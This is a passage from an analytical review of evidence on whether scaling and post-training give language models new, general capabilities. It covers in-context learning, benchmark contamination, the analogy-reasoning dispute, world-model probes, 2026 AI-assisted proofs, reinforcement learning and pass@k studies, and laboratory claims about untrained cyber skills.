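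Later research supports parts of the model. Baherwani and colleagues found that Pythia models learn to continue numbered lists abruptly, as the theory predicts. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites a study that broke the loss down by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that were not visible in the average. But *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) proposes that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the discrete-skills model accurately predicts how loss falls with the number of parameters, but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with the number of training steps.

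*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) makes two more criticisms of the original model. Researchers can identify the supposed skills only after training, and often cannot interpret them. The model also treats skills as independent, though many plainly build on others. This matters for general intelligence because one missing skill could hold back many that depend on it. In the model, each new skill helps only with the tokens that need it, so nothing a network learns could suddenly make it better at everything.

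### Do the mechanisms carry over to new tasks?

The second half of premise 3 requires a mechanism to be useful beyond the examples that produced it. Induction heads modestly meet this requirement, since they can continue a pattern of tokens that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues also found that some of these heads respond to similarities that are looser and more abstract than exact repetition.

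*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies "symbolic induction heads", which help models with tasks that depend on how items are related. These heads are similar enough to function vector heads that their output can count as a function vector, which is a representation of a task. This supports the premise better than copying does, because a representation of a task can apply to words that were not in the examples.

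These mechanisms each do a particular job, such as finding a token to copy or representing the task that a prompt implies. No experiment has found a single internal change that gives a network general ability. General intelligence might consist of many narrow mechanisms working together, but the experiments examined only a few at a time, on simple tasks.

The language models that Baherwani and colleagues studied were also small, with less than half a billion parameters. The researchers call it an open question whether their findings apply to larger models and more sophisticated capabilities. Yin and Steinhardt's results are a reason not to assume that they do. In their smallest model, induction heads and function vector heads mattered about equally for learning from examples, but in larger models this learning depended mostly on function vector heads.

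## Are the capabilities new and general, or drawn from the training data?

Premise 2 is that nobody trained large models specifically for their new capabilities, and premise 3 is that these capabilities carry over to new tasks. Both are hard to check because few people outside the companies that build the leading models know what is in the training data. A model that solves a problem may have learned a general method, picked up the pattern from examples in the prompt, or been trained on the answer.

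### Learning from the prompt

In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?* (2024), Sheng Lu, Irina Bigoulaeva and colleagues argued that many reported emergent abilities are one ability applied to different tasks. Earlier studies had usually put solved examples in the prompt or tested models after instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions. A model good at continuing patterns could use the examples to solve a task it had no prior skill in. The researchers therefore tested models with and without these aids, in more than a thousand experiments on models with 60 million to 175 billion parameters.

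Lu and colleagues tested four model families, GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon, on 22 tasks. According to Berti and colleagues, untuned models given no examples in the prompt did only marginally better than guessing and showed emergent abilities on just two tasks: a quiz on Hindu mythology, which requires memory, and a test of the grammar of invented words. Instruction-tuned models could do more tasks without examples, but these were largely tasks that untuned models could do with examples. Lu and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning helps a model apply in-context learning to instructions and does not give it a new ability to reason. The overlap suggests this, but both groups of models may have succeeded on the same tasks because those tasks were easier.

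An experiment by Elhady and colleagues (2025), described by Berti and colleagues, gives this account some support. The researchers continued training two copies of a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, one on Basque text alone and the other on Basque mixed with 20% English. Both became equally good at predicting Basque. The Basque-only copy's score on multiple-choice questions never rose sharply, but the mixed-language copy's score rose by eight points between steps 2,000 and 4,000. By then the Basque-only copy had lost almost all its in-context learning, which the researchers measured with wordless puzzles such as finding the median of a list, while the mixed-language copy had kept more than 94% of it. Training without English also changed the model's parameters far more, so it may have damaged other abilities too.

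Lu and colleagues' results do not show that the untuned models lacked the abilities, because examples also tell a model what the user wants. Without them, a model trained only to continue text may respond to a question with more questions. Berti and colleagues doubt that the findings apply to newer models, which score far higher on reasoning tests, but higher scores don't show where the abilities come from.

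Even if Lu and colleagues are right, their findings only slightly weaken the diagnostic version of the argument. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig base their claim of generality on in-context learning, and nobody trained GPT-3 for the particular tasks that users gave it in prompts. The findings would weaken the forecasting version more, because if models solve fifty new tasks by the same means, those tasks are not fifty separate signs of progress towards general intelligence. A growing list of such tasks is then weaker evidence that models will gain the capabilities they still lack.

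### Memorised answers

A more basic worry is that the test questions were in the training data. To measure the effect, Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote about a thousand new school mathematics problems to match GSM8K, a popular test set. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* reports that accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems and that some model families did systematically worse. The leading models showed little sign of memorisation. It had inflated some scores, but it could not explain most of what the best models could do.

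The importance of the training data depends on the task. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues of the Pythia models, whose training text is public. The researchers counted how often related phrases from a task's questions and answers occurred together in that text, then checked whether the models gave higher probability to outputs with higher counts. On trivia questions, the correlation grew with model size and exceeded 0.35 in the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters. On translation and school mathematics, it weakened with size, and larger models' translations contained more phrases that were absent from the training text. Scale therefore seems to improve recall of stored facts and to reduce reliance on the training text when the model has to work out the answer.

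Finding a fact in the training data doesn't prove that a model memorised it. Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models on a large collection of web text mixed with short invented biographies. When the biographies made up too small a share of the mixture, the models memorised almost none of them, even though each fact appeared thousands of times in training.

These studies deal with questions and phrases that recur in nearly the same form. They cannot rule out that a model has learned a narrow routine for a familiar kind of problem, one that fails when the problem changes slightly.

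### The dispute over analogies

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023), the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu tested GPT-3 and university students on four kinds of analogy problem. In one kind, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", and the solver must change "i j k l" in the same way. Another was a text version of Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which the solver works out the rules behind a grid and fills in the missing entry. The researchers wrote these matrix problems themselves, so GPT-3 could not have seen them in training.

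GPT-3 matched or beat the students in most settings, without training on the tasks. It was weaker at recognising when two stories had the same causal structure, and it proposed useless solutions when asked how to move gumballs between bowls with household objects. Webb and colleagues concluded that the model had acquired a general ability to find abstract patterns.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell thought the letter problems might be too familiar, since the alphabet appears everywhere in the training data. In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), they rearranged the alphabet or replaced it with symbols. Suppose an invented alphabet begins p, c, x, a, m, t. If "p c x" changes to "p c a", then "x a m" should change to "x a t", because t follows m. The rule is the same, and the prompt contains the new alphabet. People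 still did well, but the scores of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell extended the criticism to other problems. Moving the blank in a matrix to a different position hurt the models' performance but not people's. On the story problems, the order of the answer options influenced the models' choices.

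Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from Counterfactual Tasks Supports Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). Solving a problem in a strange alphabet requires keeping track of each letter's position, and language models of the time were bad at counting. A model might therefore understand the analogy and still get the answer wrong. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run short programs to do the counting, it solved the altered problems about as well as people did.

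The reply is persuasive about the cause of many of the errors, because GPT-4 could not have written a program that applied the right rule without first finding the rule. But Lewis and Mitchell asked how general the ability was, and a person can solve these problems without a computer. The dispute is partly over whether weak counting is a failure of analogical reasoning or only an obstacle to it. For premise 3, GPT-4 did carry the abstract rule over to new material, but it was much less reliable at applying the rule unaided.

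Research on the networks' internal workings has since strengthened Webb's position. Webb contributed to the 2025 study that identified symbolic induction heads, which looked at rule learning, letter strings and verbal analogies. According to Berti and colleagues, the study found the same three stages in Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Heads in early layers replace the tokens with abstract variables, so that "dog cat dog" and "red blue red" both become "A B A". Heads in the middle layers continue the pattern of variables, and later heads turn the predicted variable back into a token. A simple probe identified the variable with over 98% accuracy for tokens it had not been trained on. GPT-2 models, with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, lacked robust early-layer heads of this kind and did badly on the rule-learning task.

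In *Can Large Reasoning Models Do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (2025), Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues gave a text version of Raven's matrices to two models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 86.6% on the standard problems and DeepSeek R1 scored 80.6%. The researchers then lengthened the rows, widened the range of values, added irrelevant attributes and made the values uncertain. o3-mini's score fell to 17.0% and R1's to 23.2%, not far above guessing. Further work by the group suggests that the uncertainty caused most of the drop, since reasoning models did better than earlier models on longer rows and wider ranges.

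Both models are well behind the leading models of late 2026, so these scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. They do indicate that by 2025, replacing familiar symbols with unfamiliar ones caused less trouble than it had for GPT-3, but a model that found the right rule on a clean problem could still miss it on a messy one.

### Models of a board and a city

A model with an accurate internal picture of its subject could be expected to handle unfamiliar cases. The standard example is Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of Othello moves. A probe could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, but this shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it.

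Li and colleagues, who built Othello-GPT, tested whether the network uses its internal picture of the board to predict legal moves. In each of 1,000 positions, they edited the network's activity to change one square in that picture and left the list of moves alone. If the network relied on the picture, its predictions should then match the legal moves on the altered board. The edits reduced the average mismatch from 2.68 moves to 0.12. They worked equally well for boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce.

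In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that a network trained on Othello games represents discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. When the discs were labelled this way, even a very simple probe could recover the board position. Such a probe has little capacity to compute the position itself, so the information must already have been present in the network.

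Krakauer and colleagues see only weak evidence that the picture of the board causes the network's legal play, but the editing experiments seem to provide stronger evidence than they allow. Their other reservation, that the picture may be less compact than it appears, is harder to answer. They draw it from a 2024 analysis on the forum LessWrong. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* found that the network updates the board with many small rules tied to particular squares. One such rule might apply only when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. A person needs only one rule, that a move flips any line of opposing discs it encloses, and could use it immediately on a board of a different size, where rules tied to particular squares would not help.

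*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to detect such gaps from a network's behaviour alone. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, a network with an accurate model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different positions, it should allow at least some different continuations. An Othello network trained on random games did well on both tests. One trained on championship games did badly, although nearly all its moves were legal.

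They also trained networks on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks almost always gave legal turns and usually reached the destination. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map that the directions implied, it contained streets that do not exist, some of which ran over others. Closing 1% of the streets reduced the accuracy of the directions from nearly 100% to 67%, although a driver with a correct map could have gone around the closures.

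*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a later study led by Vafa, reported a similar result in physics. A network learned to predict the orbits of planets accurately. But when the researchers adapted it to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions did not follow Newton's law of gravity, and the law that best fitted them was nonsense. The network had apparently learned to predict orbits without learning the principle behind them.

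All these networks were small and trained on a single subject. Large language models would benefit more from sharing structure between tasks, and there is some sign that they do share it. Chen and colleagues (2025) studied 20 open models in six languages. Berti and colleagues report that in newer models, a larger share of the neurons involved in language responded to all six. Disabling these shared neurons did disproportionately more harm than disabling those specific to one language.

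Researchers had found that a probe could estimate the locations of cities from a language model's internal activity. In *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims*, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) warn against treating findings like this as signs of AGI. They ran probes on much simpler systems that nobody had suggested were generally intelligent, including networks with random parameters and standard statistical methods for compressing data. These systems also contained information about the outside world.

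In one example, a probe could predict inflation from the internal activity of a language model trained on statements by central bankers. The probe also predicted higher inflation when the text described a growing number of birds. It had learned a general association with things increasing, and its success on real economic data might easily have been mistaken for an understanding of prices.

The warning applies fully to studies that only find a correlation. The evidence from Othello-GPT is stronger, because the same probing method did far worse on an untrained copy, and editing the network's internal representation of the board changed the moves it predicted. However, Othello-GPT can only predict Othello moves. Its accurate model of one game helps to establish the first half of premise 3, that something has changed inside the network, but it is hardly evidence of general intelligence.

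### Does intelligence have to do more with less?

Krakauer and colleagues think the debate has overlooked compactness. In their account, a system has an emergent property only if a new, smaller description can predict its behaviour without the underlying details. They consider a sudden jump in test scores neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Engineers, for example, can describe flowing water by its mass and pressure without tracking the position of every molecule. For a language model, the equivalent would be a small set of internal variables that explain how it performs a task without reference to its billions of parameters.

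Training makes claims of emergence harder to establish. Water molecules follow simple laws and contain no information about waves, whereas training fits every parameter of a language model to an enormous record of human knowledge. If language describes the world almost completely, a large enough network could store that description piece by piece without forming a compact model of anything. Its answers might look the same either way, so Krakauer and colleagues want evidence from inside the network. Their most persuasive example is an image-processing network whose internal features reorganised at a turning point in its test error. They regard most claims of emergence in language models as unproven.

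Krakauer and colleagues separate emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A calculator contains many efficient procedures but cannot relate them to each other or adapt them to a new purpose. A gifted mathematician may be poor at sums but can see that one idea covers many cases, as the inverse-square law covers gravity, electric charge and sound. They describe intelligence as doing "more with less" and see language models as doing more with more. They add that a person can reorganise what they know after hearing one sentence of explanation, and that nobody has yet demonstrated this in a language model.

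In-context learning is almost a counterexample, since a model often applies a newly defined word or rule immediately. But the model doesn't retain what it learned in the next conversation, while a person who finally understands something usually does.

The broader argument combines several kinds of efficiency that should be judged separately. Krakauer and colleagues include energy use, which seems separate from intelligence. If two people could solve the same problems but one needed twice as much food, nobody would think that person half as intelligent. Energy use matters a great deal to the cost of running a data centre, but it doesn't affect whether an answer shows understanding.

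Learning from little experience is hard to separate from intelligence, as Chollet argued. Many real tasks offer only a few examples, and a system that needs a million will fail at them, so slow learning also limits generality. Chollet's measure also allows for what is built into a learner. This matters when comparing models with people, because evolution shaped the human brain before any individual began to learn. How well a trained model learns a new task from a few examples may be a better comparison than the size of its training set.

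The case for compactness is strongest when the alternative is pure memorisation. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stored a sensible reply to every possible conversation and looked up the right one each time. It would talk like an intelligent person, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. Anyone who agrees with him must accept that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its answers, a claim that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig deny.

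But no such machine could exist, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of just 20 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any real system that handles open-ended conversation must compress what it has learned to some degree. Block's example supports requiring some compactness, but not the elegance that Krakauer and colleagues admire in physics. A network that used a thousand overlapping rules where a person used one would be clumsy, but it would be odd to deny it intelligence for that reason alone if the rules still worked on new problems. If they failed when a street closed, that would be a better objection than their clumsiness.

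### Proofs that did not exist before

The best evidence against memorisation comes from mathematics, because a model cannot have memorised a proof that nobody had written. In 2026, AI models solved several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

One concerned 3-SAT, a basic problem in computer science. A 3-SAT puzzle has n variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions such as "x is true or y is false or z is true". The task is to decide whether some choice of values meets every condition. Trying all the combinations takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Faster methods existed, but their worst-case running time still grew exponentially with n. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that this was unavoidable, and many other results relied on it.

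Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis. The notation 2^o(n) means that the exponent divided by n, the number of variables, approaches zero as n grows. If the exponent were the square root of n, for example, a puzzle with 10,000 variables would have an exponent of 100 instead of 10,000. The algorithm need not be that fast, since any exponent that meets this definition would disprove the hypothesis. The algorithm also counts how many choices of values work, which is a harder problem.

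According to Anthropic, an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 with no human input, after producing 14 million tokens. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation, and the result was confirmed in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The training data could not have contained the answer and, if anything, would have biased the model toward concluding that no such algorithm existed.

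The proof still builds on earlier work. The paper cites 92 works, on subjects that include tensors and an eight-dimensional number system called the octonions. Human mathematicians do the same, and premise 3 requires only that known methods carry over to new problems. Premise 2 is less secure because, although nobody trained the model on this particular result, developers do train models for mathematics in general, often with reinforcement learning.

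The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, was a still more famous problem. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it gives mathematicians precise control over how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They compared the theorem with the standard, expert-vetted Lean statement of the hypothesis and ran the proof through several independent checkers. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors.

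An earlier human draft existed, but Claude could not have copied a finished proof from it. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) notes that Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared parts of a long proof, written without AI, with other mathematicians months earlier. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Masullo's work as a distinct approach that is, by Masullo's own account, far from ready.

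Alpöge's role matters more. He steered the work towards an argument that Sergei Stepanov had used to settle a related problem, in a setting that has a concept called multiplicity. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute, and Claude worked out how much of it the proof would need. Carrying an argument from one domain to another closely resembles the analogical reasoning that Krakauer and colleagues consider the mark of intelligence. Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

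Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that the collaboration took months and argues that AGI would not have needed a human guide. The need for a guide is a good reason not to credit Claude with the whole proof, but it is weaker evidence against general intelligence, since most people could not have proved the hypothesis with any amount of guidance. Marcus's argument also does not apply to the core of the 3-SAT algorithm.

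Breadth is the larger gap in the evidence. Williams suggests that the intelligence needed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Mathematics has an unusual advantage because a computer can check a finished proof with certainty. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That would cover a great deal of science and engineering, but much less of ordinary life, where people often disagree about what counts as a good result.

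The proofs also leave the question of efficiency open. Marcus puts the length of the Riemann proof at 250,000 pages and calls it "hardly elegant". Some of this length arose because the Lean library had to include proofs of any published theorems missing from the standard library. By November 25, a second version had 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original, and Rubinstein has been checking it too. The length of a first proof is therefore poor evidence that the model had found no compact idea.

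People may be able to check a result without understanding the idea behind it. After an AI model helped to refute the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim in algebra, the mathematician Akhil Mathew told Fortune (2026) that he could check the answer but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Rubinstein has begun to write such an account of the Riemann proof, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The second draft is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen unproved statements.

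## Does scale produce new capabilities, or do other changes in training and use?

Premise 4 is that more scale will bring the capabilities that models still lack. When Gwern defended the scaling hypothesis in 2020, scale meant a larger network trained to predict more text, and little else separated GPT-3 from GPT-2. Since 2024, developers have also changed how they train models after next-token prediction, how much computation a model uses for each answer, and what software surrounds it. A new capability may result more from one of these changes than from scale.

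### What has changed besides scale

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, developers give a model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with a known result or coding tasks with a set of tests. The model writes several answers to each problem. Training then makes the tokens in correct answers more probable and those in wrong answers less so. A common method, GRPO, decides how strongly to reinforce an answer by comparing its reward with the rewards of the other answers to the same problem:

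advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model answers a question 16 times and gets it right four times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.58. Training on these advantages requires no worked solutions. It takes more training compute, but adds no parameters and no new text to imitate. Because this training optimizes reward instead of next-token prediction, a scaling law for loss does not predict its results.

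Models also use more computation while answering. Each token takes about the same amount of computation, so a model can use more on a problem only by writing more tokens. Reasoning models do this by writing long chains of thought; 10,000 tokens take roughly a hundred times as much computation as 100. A developer can also sample many answers and keep the most common one. Both methods add computation after training, so a finished model can score higher without an increase in scale.

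Finally, developers connect models to tools. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic model as a language model plus a "harness", the code that controls how the model is called. The harness builds the prompt, runs any tool the model requests, such as a web search, stores the result and calls the model again until the task is finished. In a simple case, GPT-4 succeeded on Webb's altered letter puzzles once it could run programs to do the counting. The capability belongs to the model and its tools together, and the same model may fail with a different harness.

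Gains from longer answers or better tools would appear as vertical jumps on a graph of test scores against training compute. A reader who assumed that only scale had changed would mistake these jumps for emergence.

### Self-correction in DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment with this kind of training. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. They applied reinforcement learning without first training the model on examples of reasoning, and rewarded only a correct final answer and the required format.

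Over 10,400 training steps, the resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. Taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 86.7%. The reinforcement learning cost about $202,000 in rented computing time and did not change the model's number of parameters.

R1-Zero's answers also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and rose sharply after step 8,000. An intermediate version of the model interrupted one solution to write "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." Guo and colleagues presented this as a strategy the model had developed without anyone teaching it.

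A change in the training settings at least partly explains the timing. At step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and they report that both length and performance jumped as a result. The training method, GRPO, may also have encouraged long answers for reasons unrelated to reasoning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens is therefore penalised a tenth as much per token as a wrong answer of 1,000, which favours longer answers when the model is wrong.

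Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 mathematics questions before any reinforcement learning. It already wrote "Aha!" and "wait", and sometimes proposed to check its work. R1-Zero, the version trained with reinforcement learning, did this more often, but answers with more self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that the base model's training data included many examples of written-out reasoning, and some web pages containing answers generated by OpenAI's models.

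*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. In 18 models trained by reinforcement learning from base models that hardly ever used the word, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. But the word remained almost absent in 17 of them, and "hmm", "hold on" and similar phrases did not take its place. In OLMo-3, "wait" went from at most 0.04 uses per thousand tokens to about 4 during a middle stage of training, when the developers added examples of reasoning. Reinforcement learning then raised it to nearly 13.

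The models' words of self-correction, such as "wait", came mostly from training text, and reinforcement learning sometimes made them more frequent. How often the models use these words is a poor measure of what reinforcement learning contributes, because most of the models improved greatly without using them more. R1-Zero's 62-point gain on the AIME needs an explanation whether or not the model already used "wait" before reinforcement learning.

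### Pass@k: can the model do it at all?

One possible explanation is that the base model could already solve the problems, but only occasionally. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%. Researchers estimate pass@k by making n attempts, counting the correct ones and calculating the chance that a random selection of k attempts would include a correct one.

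Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large k. Imagine ten problems, each of which a base model solves 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the model solves six of them 90% of the time and the other four never:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 18 | 60% | 60% |
| 50 | 92% | 60% |
| 256 | almost 100% | 60% |

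The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more of the problems if it has enough attempts.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. In mathematics, coding and problems with images, they found that reinforcement learning raised this share when k was small but lowered it when k was large. When they trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, but pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. In another comparison, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had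 made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but had made its solutions less varied. By contrast, training a small model on a stronger model's written reasoning raised its scores at every value of k.

Guessing could inflate the base model's results. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had solved seven such AIME problems. They could judge six of these clearly, and on five of the six they found at least one answer reached by sound reasoning. The pattern was similar in coding, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

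Other experiments support their account. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, although longer training modestly improved its reasoning.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested which token choices account for the gain from reinforcement learning. They had a four-billion-parameter base model answer 120 AIME problems, but wherever its preferred next token differed from that of a copy trained with reinforcement learning, they inserted the copy's token. Inserting tokens at about 4% of positions recovered 90.5% of the gain from training, which had raised pass@1 from 10% to 19.3%. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained copy did, recovered 35% of the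 gain by itself. The base model must have had most of the necessary knowledge. The choice of tokens still mattered, because each inserted token changed everything written after it, and inserting the base model's own preferred tokens at the same points helped much less.

### Can reinforcement learning create an ability?

GRPO's formula suggests why training might stay within the base model's limits. If all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, cites a formal proof that methods of this kind cannot make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. Practising on easier problems may still indirectly improve the model's performance on problems it can't initially solve.

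In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used 256 attempts per problem to find problems at or just beyond a model's limit. They trained the model on a stronger model's solutions to about 20 of these problems, then applied reinforcement learning, and repeated the process for three rounds. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. This is good evidence that post-training can extend what a model can do, but the new ideas may have come from the stronger model.

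The results for agents are more favourable to reinforcement learning alone. In *KARL* (2026), a trained agent's best result in two attempts beat its base model's best in sixteen. Sixteen attempts are too few to settle the question, because Yue and colleagues' base models often caught up only after tens or hundreds. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) allowed 64 attempts, each with up to five rounds of searching. On each of two sets of questions, the trained agent solved five problems that the base agent never solved, and failed one that the base agent solved. On mathematics, which was not part of the training, each agent solved three problems that the other did not. This suggests how much luck can change the results, so the gains on the two question sets are encouraging but small.

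Effects are likely to be larger on long tasks, where small gains in accuracy per step compound, as Sinha and colleagues showed. On a task of 20 steps, a model that gets each step right half the time and never corrects a mistake will succeed about once in a million attempts, so even its pass@256 is practically zero. If training raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will succeed 36% of the time. By the standard of pass@k, training has created an ability, although it has only made each step more reliable. The dispute depends partly on whether the capability is defined as completing a step or the whole task.

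Combining skills is another test, closer to general intelligence. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills, teaching each skill separately, and the models almost always failed problems that needed both. Accuracy also stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, had better results with a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Their models solved puzzles with more numbers and with structures absent from training.

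Much of the difference seems to come from what the model practises. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the second depended on the answer to the first. Training on these pairs raised a four-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69%. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to solve chains of algebra problems, but only if the model had already seen some two-part examples as well as learning the separate skills. That conflicts with an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning taught a model to combine skills it already had.

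On this evidence, reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities reliable, and it can extend them when the base model is already close to success. But the pass@k studies mostly used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and the leading laboratories train far larger ones. The mathematical proofs of 2026 do not resolve the dispute either, since they came from finished models. Crediting reinforcement learning with them would require knowing how often the base models could have found the same ideas.

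### What laboratories say about untrained capabilities

Laboratories sometimes say that a capability arose without specific training. The most prominent case from 2026 is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic at first released only to selected organisations because of its skill at attacking software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks and that the skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour.

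*How scary is Claude Mythos* reports that Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, turned a flaw it had found in the Firefox browser into a working attack 1% of the time, while Mythos Preview succeeded 72% of the time. Even at 1%, Opus 4.6 would have had a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts if every flaw were equally hard to exploit. The test therefore shows a very large gain in reliability, but it doesn't show that the earlier model lacked the ability.

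Anthropic's explanation is much harder to check. An attack either works or fails, so writing one resembles the coding tasks on which developers train models, and the web contains plenty of text about security flaws. To establish the cause, Anthropic would have to compare versions of the model trained with and without each ingredient. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes the argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of security tests. If so, the cause is less likely to be something peculiar to Anthropic's training. Anthropic attributes the capabilities to practice on related skills, not to size. Even if that is right, it supports the premises that capabilities can arise without individual training and carry over to new tasks, but it is little evidence that more scale will produce the other capabilities that general intelligence requires.

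Anthropic's own checks give reason for caution about early impressions. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes the company's report that staff had credited the model with several major independent research contributions. When Anthropic investigated, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than, or different from, what staff had first thought, and that some were "reliable execution of a human-specified approach".

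### The AAAI survey

Many researchers doubted in early 2025 that scale would be enough. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research. According to The Decoder, 67% of them came from academia and 53% from North America. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* puts the corporate share at 19%, so the survey is a better guide to academic opinion than to the views of people who build the leading models.

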